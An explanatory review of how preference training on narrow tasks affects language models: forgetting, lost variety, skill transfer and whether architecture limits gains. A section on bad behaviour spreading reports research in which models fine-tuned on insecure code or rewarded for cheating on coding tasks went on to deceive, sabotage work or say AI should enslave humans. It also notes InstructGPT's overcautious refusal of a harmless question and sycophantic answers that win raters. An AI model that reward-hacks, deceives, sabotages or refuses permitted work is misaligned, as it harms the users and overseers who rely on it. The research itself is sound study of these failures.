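On a narrow task, a team can check whether the model has room to improve by sampling many answers from it and having careful raters pick the best. If the raters clearly prefer these to the model's usual answers, the test can still detect improvement and the model can already produce better answers than it usually does. If they see no difference, the team should test the model on more difficult prompts before concluding that it has reached a limit.

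### What is a small gain worth?

A small gain on a benchmark can correspond to a difference that people notice. Shen and colleagues combined their prompt selection with early training on mathematics and code. This raised their larger model's average score (about 150 billion parameters) by 1.1 points on one automatic test set and 1.4 on a harder one. In human evaluation, the overall score rose by 3.2 points, from 64.4 to 67.6, a gain that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The human evaluation used different prompts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the automatic ones. The gain on creative writing was 2.5 points and less certain (p = 0.09).

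The value of one point also depends on where the model starts. Going from 50% to 51% correct removes 2% of the errors, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Suppose a model fills in forms with 20 fields, and its errors in different fields are independent. At 98% accuracy per field, 33% of the forms need correcting. At 99%, 18% do. A team that handles thousands of forms a day might reasonably pay for many comparisons to gain that point.

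A team also has to confirm that the gain is real. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 comparisons, nearly 15% of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected to train their summariser. Late in a project, checking whether a round helped can therefore take as much labelling as the round itself.

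## What does narrow training change outside the task?

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves one kind of answer can also improve or worsen others. A test on the narrow task can't show these changes.

### Skills lost in training InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, even though raters much preferred its answers. They called this loss an alignment tax. The table shows few-shot results for 175-billion-parameter models, meaning most prompts included a few worked examples. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene.

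| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

F1 and BLEU both measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer, so part of the drop may come from a change in style. A model that replies in a full sentence when the reference is a single name scores lower because of the extra words.

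The last column shows the results of a remedy, in which the team also trained the model during PPO to predict ordinary pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for every practice answer. The added text doubled the training time and barely changed how raters judged the answers. The remedy worked less well on DROP without the worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the version trained with pretraining text 15.2. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations scored 15.8, so most of that loss may come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

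Raising the KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing pretraining text into the training. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model on the training prompts but does not directly limit what it does on other prompts, whereas pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing.

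Longer training made the losses outside the task worse. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of a run that already included pretraining text, again using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. The extra training didn't help on the main task either.

### Why training on the model's own answers forgets less

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills through later training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting imitation and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some runs imitated example answers, while others used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested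 them on six unrelated benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and barely changed scores on the old benchmarks. Imitation reached similar accuracy only with much larger drops on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains from imitation came with substantial drops.

Their explanation is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a checker accepts any even number, and the model writes 4 half the time, 8 a tenth of the time and odd numbers otherwise. Keeping only the accepted answers gives 4 with probability 83% and 8 with probability 17%. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Training the model to imitate a teacher that always writes 8 would make it just as accurate, but the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

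Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's accepted answers gives the always-correct policy closest to the original model. They also prove that reinforcement learning with accept-or-reject rewards converges to the closest correct policy the model can represent, but this proof assumes a convex family of policies, which large networks generally do not form.

One experiment tested whether forgetting depends on how far a model moves from the original. A small network was pretrained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the digit task predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96. This KL divergence was averaged over the original model's answers. The KL penalty averages over the trained model's answers instead, and that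 version gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.71.

Imitation isn't harmful in itself. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the small network's existing answers and trained the network to imitate them. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

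In a comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions, GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers both caused little forgetting. Ordinary imitation caused more, and so did SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Basic DPO also uses fixed pairs, so it may cause more forgetting than PPO. But the SimPO result may not apply to DPO, because SimPO's incorrect answers came from another model, while DPO pairs often come from an earlier version of the model being trained.

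*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained by imitation also forgot much less when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using only the original model's answers was not enough. This is a reason to refresh the policy's answers regularly during preference training, in addition to the benefits to the reward model.

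Both studies used verifiable rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 can't rise further once every answer is correct, but a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores, so the policy may keep changing. This could be one reason InstructGPT lost so much performance outside the task, even though PPO also trains on the model's own answers.

### Later tests of the claim

Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting when a model learns several tasks in a row. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in pretraining, which would make those skills easier to keep. The models forgot earlier tasks under both imitation and reinforcement learning. A KL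 penalty on the current task didn't prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If scores on an earlier task run from 0 to 1, the average score can change by at most

√(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence between the old and new policies on the earlier task's own prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task instead, which is much easier. Luo and colleagues argue that this works as a substitute only if the new and old tasks are similar enough.

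*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) disputes the importance of training on the model's own answers. It studied distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. At equal learning rates, training on the model's own answers caused slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate had a larger effect. With one of the two loss functions tested, a low rate avoided the loss of earlier skills and still reached top accuracy on the new task. Chen and colleagues had found that ordinary imitation did not reach its target at a low rate. The results may differ because a teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single example answer.

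Distance from the original model doesn't fully explain forgetting either. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training runs moved almost exactly the same distance from the original model, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other only 83%. The study used a different measure of distance, so it doesn't directly contradict the link with KL, but it suggests that a team shouldn't rely on one number to tell whether a model has kept its other skills.

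### Better summaries of new texts, but less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to summarise Reddit posts, using Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. They then tested the models on news articles, which the task training had not included. With GPT-4 as judge, the RLHF model beat the supervised model on both kinds of text. Both models did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts, so RLHF improved the news summaries without reducing the drop in quality on new material.

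The reward model transferred well to news, where it predicted human choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts. Raters also agreed with one another less on news. Best-of-16 with this reward model did better than RLHF on both.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by generating 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning, as measured by repeated phrases and by the similarity of the summaries' embeddings (numerical representations of their content). A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

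Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and didn't have this effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in their instruction-following models, but they suspect their measures don't work well on long answers.

In one set of summarization experiments, raising the KL penalty lowered both performance and variety among summaries of the same post, although in theory a stronger penalty preserves variety.

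The loss of variety hardly matters to someone who wants one summary of one post, but it matters more to someone who wants advertising ideas or fictional characters. It also leaves raters with fewer distinct answers to compare in the next round.

### Why answers converge on the familiar

Raters' preference for familiar text is one cause. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that raters tend to prefer text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons won't remove this bias or others that raters share.

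A very small bias can have a large effect. Suppose two jokes are equally good, the reference model tells the more familiar one 60% of the time, and raters unknowingly add 0.1 × ln(reference probability) to each joke's score. The familiar joke then scores 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04 points, higher, so raters choose it 51% of the time. The best policy tells it 77% of the time at β = 0.05 and 92% of the time at β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT.

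Models can lose variety during supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, a preference-training method, reduced it. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites other work in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised training. It also finds that models can be more varied than the people they are meant to imitate.

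Changes outside the task sometimes come from the example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Having people compare more of these stories might not remove the habit, because raters may like each story when they read it on its own.

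The effect can extend to simple random choices. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. These models had gone through several stages of training, so the result doesn't show how much preference training contributed.

### When bad behaviour spreads

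In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and several open models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

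*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The damage from narrow fine-tuning varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

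Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their models imitated harmful examples without receiving rewards. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could have a similar effect when it rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks taken from its own model training. Once the model had learned to cheat in training, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. Preference training on ordinary chats then improved its behaviour in chats, but some misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

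These experiments suggest that exploiting a faulty reward could change a model's behaviour outside the task. But their training data or rewards favoured clearly harmful or dishonest behaviour, so they don't imply that asking people to choose the better summary of a forum post will make a model malicious. The refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges, and sycophantic answers that win raters' approval, are closer to dishonesty than an overlong summary is, but we don't yet know whether these milder faults spread in the same way.

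Anthropic also found that misbehavior spread much less beyond the task when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though the model still cheated. This resembles Betley and colleagues' result with the security class. Removing the exploitable reward is still safer for a team doing preference training.

### Skills that transfer

Preference training can also improve skills that the data hardly cover. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's training data. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also attempted a similar request in Swedish but answered mostly in English. These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

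On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the largest PPO model gave answers that were both true and informative 75% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the PPO model gave true answers 88% of the time, but only 38% of its answers were both true and informative.

Training to follow instructions also carried over to harmful ones. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, the automatic toxicity score was 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.427 for the PPO model. InstructGPT was also too cautious about some simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came from telling raters to reward humility about what the model knows.

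InstructGPT was trained on broad data, so these results may overstate how much narrow training transfers to other tasks. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models are better evidence because their training was narrower, and the models' improvement carried over to another kind of summarising.

### What determines whether other tasks gain or lose

The effect of one small training step on another task depends on the directions of the two tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is the direction of weight change that improves performance on that task fastest. The step improves the other task if the gradients point in similar directions, makes it worse if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect if they are at right angles. Learning to find the main point of a Reddit post probably helps a model do the same with news articles. Learning to keep every answer under 48 tokens could make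 its essays worse.

The size of the change matters too. Luo and colleagues' analysis implies that, close to the original policy, doubling every weight change roughly quadruples the KL divergence on an earlier task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. The models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew, though larger models lost less. Restarting from the supervised model each round, as in Wolf and colleagues' best runs, also prevents changes from accumulating across rounds.

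The mix of training data can matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained to imitate examples with fixed instructions failed when the instructions changed. When the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning, imitation matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the decision-making tasks tested. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that imitation carries over to new problems if the training data cover the necessary methods well enough. These results are a reason to vary the wording, length and subject of a narrow summariser's training prompts, even when users all want the same kind of summary.

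### Limiting the side effects

InstructGPT and Meta's practice of adding general data to its social chat training both provide good evidence for mixing in other data. The mixture should include data for any skills users still need. A team without the original pretraining data can save some prompts from earlier tasks and train on them again, a method called replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bases its version on a bound like Luo and colleagues', in which forgetting depends on how much the model changes on those earlier prompts.

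For teams that can't keep old data, Luo and colleagues propose recording which weights moved most during each task and penalising further changes to them during later tasks. They report less forgetting across three model sizes. The method assumes that the weights that moved most matter most to the old task, which is only roughly true.

Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a small module alongside them. The best-known version, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have 131,072 in total, or about 0.8% as many. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, so a company can use the module for summaries and switch it off for everything else.

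The module offers no such protection while it is active. Betley and colleagues trained their open models with modules of this kind, and the bad behaviour still spread. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained on code and mathematics with LoRA forgot less than models trained by updating all the weights, but in many cases they also learned less.

A team can also average the weights from before and after training, as Wolf and colleagues did to choose a new starting point for each round. Yong Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that averaging gave a better balance between reward and retained skills than the other methods they compared. Averaging usually loses some of the gain on the narrow task, and a team has to test several averages to find an acceptable one.

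Lost variety needs different remedies. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance, which increased variety but weakened the effect of the preference training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, which needs no training. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can recover variety that the model still has but rarely shows when asked for a single answer.

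A team can't tell whether any of these methods has worked without testing the model outside the task. Before training, it can set aside prompts that test other skills, along with harmful requests and ordinary questions about values and advice. It can then run each new version of the model on this set and compare the results with the original model's. Drawing several answers to each prompt also shows whether the answers have become less varied.

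Such tests need to be fairly large. If two models each answer 500 separate questions and score about 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. With 5,000 questions each, it is about 1.6 points.

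## Is the architecture what sets the limit?

Any network of fixed size has a limit on what it can compute. In practice, preference training on a narrow task may get near that limit or stop earlier for other reasons. Two results together would show that the architecture was the cause: a model stops improving despite accurate and plentiful feedback, and a model with a different architecture improves further on the same feedback.

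It is hard to test whether architecture sets the limit in language models, because changing the architecture normally means pretraining a new model. A network with twice as many layers may write better summaries before it receives any feedback, and that head start could explain a later lead. Researchers would therefore have to pretrain both architectures on the same text. They would also have to show that the smaller model hadn't stalled because of poor training settings, such as too few sampled answers per prompt.

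No published study of RLHF seems to meet these conditions. Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters, and the larger ones gained less, so their results give no sign that size limited the smaller ones. Size did help in an experiment with verifiable rewards, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated with later work). A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, needed only one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake a conventional 8-billion-parameter model. But the two models were also pretrained differently, which could explain the lead.

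The closest result comes from simulated robots, which learn without pretraining on text. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) reports that agents reliably learned hard tasks, such as making a simulated dog trot, with a larger critic and existing improvements to the algorithm. The critic is a network that predicts future reward, like PPO's value function, and is needed only during training.

An architectural limit can also be in the reward model, the network that judges the answers. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, widening the reward model's layers largely prevented the collapse, and in Gao and colleagues' runs, larger reward models allowed a higher peak in true reward. The policy's design stayed the same in both cases, so a team can fix such a limit without redesigning the model that people use.

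### How much information do comparisons carry?

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons therefore carried at most 65,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. Rater errors reduce this further. If a rater picks the better summary 83% of the time, each choice provides only about 0.34 bits about which summary is better.

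Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter policy could store about 13 billion bits, some 200,000 times as much information as the comparisons contained. Training the policy on a million summaries adds no information about the raters.

The company makes a related argument about reinforcement learning in general. Each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on the model and the answer it wrote. The number, called the advantage, is how far the answer's reward was above or below average. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so if the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, each answer provides about one bit of information, however long it is. If every answer to a prompt fails, the advantage is always zero and the model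 learns nothing from that prompt.

Thinking Machines used LoRA to test how much capacity reinforcement learning requires. At rank 1, the smallest setting, each LoRA matrix is a single row or column, which gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 3 million trainable weights. Training on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each provided at most about 320,000 bits of information, one per answer. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, within the noise of the experiment. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token carries information, learning slowed at low ranks once the matrices ran out of capacity, but the reinforcement learning runs showed no such slowdown.

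Counting the bits a network can store doesn't measure what it can compute, though. The instruction to multiply two 20-digit numbers is short, but a small network may be unable to carry it out in one pass, however many bits it can store.

### How few weights need to change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably. Some of the models were trained on preferences and others on checked answers. In Llama models trained with DPO, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same in the 8-billion-parameter version and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

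They then repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for the model trained with all weights free to change. The frozen weights still take part in every calculation, and the researchers knew which ones to freeze only after a full run, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the network is spare capacity.

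Rounding also makes the changes look sparser than they are. Models usually compute in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before the network's calculations change. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, that takes roughly 650 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights looked unchanged after one step, even though training had computed a change for about 99% of them.

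The training data also affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that over 90% of the weights had changed in DPO models trained on answers unlike their own. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share also shrinks during training. Many rounds of feedback could therefore change far more weights than one round does.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, which control fixed patterns of change across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1. With 196 numbers it reached 53.2, close to the 55.2 from training all 7.6 billion weights. The gain on GSM8K alone is harder to judge because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

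Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Tiny updates also failed to improve small models. A small update is therefore enough only when the model has already learned most of what the task requires in pretraining.

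The experiments with rank-1 LoRA, 13 parameters and BF16 rounding all used mathematics with verifiable rewards. Preference training might need larger changes to the weights, for example to teach a house style unlike anything the model normally writes. The DPO models are better evidence about preference training, and the limit of one bit per comparison applies to any task.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

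A network with plenty of room may still fail to produce the answers that would earn good feedback. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from verifiable tasks and uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it within k attempts with probability

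1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 80% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts (k) | Original model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Training makes the model much better on a single attempt, but the original model solves more of the test within eight attempts.

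In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at pass@128. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read one model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it could solve, and for 24 of them they found at least one answer with valid reasoning.

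They also tested a distilled model, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate solutions from its much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It had a clearly higher pass@k than the original at every k tested. Distillation had not changed the network's size, so the network had room for abilities that reinforcement learning had not brought out.

One reply is that most runs are too short. ProRL, a method from 2025, trains for thousands of steps and periodically makes the current policy the new reference model, much as Ackermann and colleagues did with summaries. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that with a fixed reference, the KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward and training stalls. This stalling can't fully explain the fall in pass@256, because Yue and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from that run.

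Newer results are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common outcome was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one coding test.

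A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. Training that raises the success rate to one in ten makes success within 1,024 attempts almost certain, although the original model could already write the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. They also found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy missing from the original's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers is a small sample, and a strategy that the original uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

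The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to find and use information. After three iterations, the agent did better with two attempts than the original model with sixteen. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve every one within 64 attempts. Changing the training objective may provide stronger evidence of new ability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the trained model had higher pass@k than the original in most settings, even at very large k, but it solved only three additional problems on one competition test.

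The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. For someone who can make only one attempt, raising the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten makes an ability usable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes using "creation" only when search, interaction or new information lets the model reach answers it couldn't practically reach before. On that view, reinforcement learning can contribute to new abilities, but the reward alone doesn't create them.

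If all of a model's answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, a right-or-wrong check gives it nothing to learn from. A human rater can still choose the better of two bad summaries, so preference training can improve a model in steps even when it never writes a good summary at first. Pass@k doesn't apply directly to summaries, because no check decides whether one is correct. But Kirk and colleagues found that the best of 16 drafts beat the RLHF model's summaries, so that network could already produce better ones.

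### Changing the training but keeping the network

If a stalled model improves when only its training or reward changes, its architecture was not what had stopped it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with verifiable rewards in *BroRL*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps of ProRL training. More training with 16 answers per prompt brought no further gain in mathematics and eventually made the model worse, but the same network improved again when trained with 512 answers per prompt.

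Sampling more answers helps because correct ones can be rare. If the model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, 16 answers have an 8% chance of including a correct one, compared with 92% for 512 answers. Liu and colleagues also show that an update can lower the probability of unsampled correct answers, and that this happens less with larger samples. They also doubled the maximum text length for the later training, which may explain part of the improvement over the earlier plateau.

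Some plateaus can be overcome with even smaller changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes restarting a run from an apparent plateau with a constant learning rate. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves to such runs to estimate their performance ceilings, and finds that some training choices raise the ceiling while others mainly change how quickly a model approaches it. A plateau therefore depends on both the network and its training method, and changing the method may be enough to improve performance.

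*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two rewards for training three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One reward only reinforced answers to which the models already assigned high probability, while the other reinforced success at the task. The first brought limited gains, and the second brought larger and more stable ones. The choice of reward therefore made a large difference to the same models, although neither reward came from people.

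In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models improved when trained on actual correctness but barely improved when trained on feedback that imitated human checking, so the feedback limited them more than the network did. Shen and colleagues' automatic checks also kept helping for longer than a learned reward did, though on different tasks. Nobody can run the same comparison on the tone of a sales reply, because no exact reward exists for it.

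### Why successive commercial models can't settle this

A company's new model often beats its old one on a narrow task, but the company seldom discloses everything it changed. The new model may have more parameters, different pretraining data, a longer context window or more reinforcement learning, or it may use more computing time on each answer. Any of these could explain a higher score. Meta published unusual detail about its social chat models, but the starting checkpoint for each version is still unclear. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 is more useful because the two share an architecture, but it shows only that training helped, not where improvement would have stopped.

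### When the design does matter

Some tasks need a different design however good the feedback is. A model with a context window of 8,192 tokens can read about 6,000 English words at once, so it can't read a 30,000-word contract in one piece. A team can split the contract, but a definition on page 2 may change the meaning of a clause on page 60. Preference training can't teach the model to use a definition that isn't in its context window. Developers can sometimes extend the window without adding parameters, so overcoming this limit doesn't always require a larger network.

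A missing type of input causes a similar problem. Suppose a text-only model writes advertisements to go with photographs. Raters who see the photographs will prefer text that matches them, but the model can't see them. More comparisons may teach it safe phrases that suit most pictures, but it can still call a red coat blue if the prompt doesn't mention the colour.

Speed requirements can also force a change. A code editor, for example, has to suggest an edit before the programmer types it. Training changes a network's weights, which doesn't normally change the time the network needs to produce each token. It can shorten the answers, but if even a short answer arrives too late, the team needs a smaller network, a faster design or better hardware.

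A model can also be too small. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters can store at most 25 megabytes. It couldn't memorise a product catalogue that compresses to 100 megabytes, although it might answer questions well if a search tool supplied the relevant page.

A team that suspects its model is too small can train it to imitate excellent answers from experts or from a stronger model. If imitation produces better work than preference training did, the network was large enough, and the team should look for the problem in the feedback or the training method. If imitation also falls short, the team can pretrain a larger network on the same text and train it on the same examples. A clear improvement would be good evidence that size was the limit.
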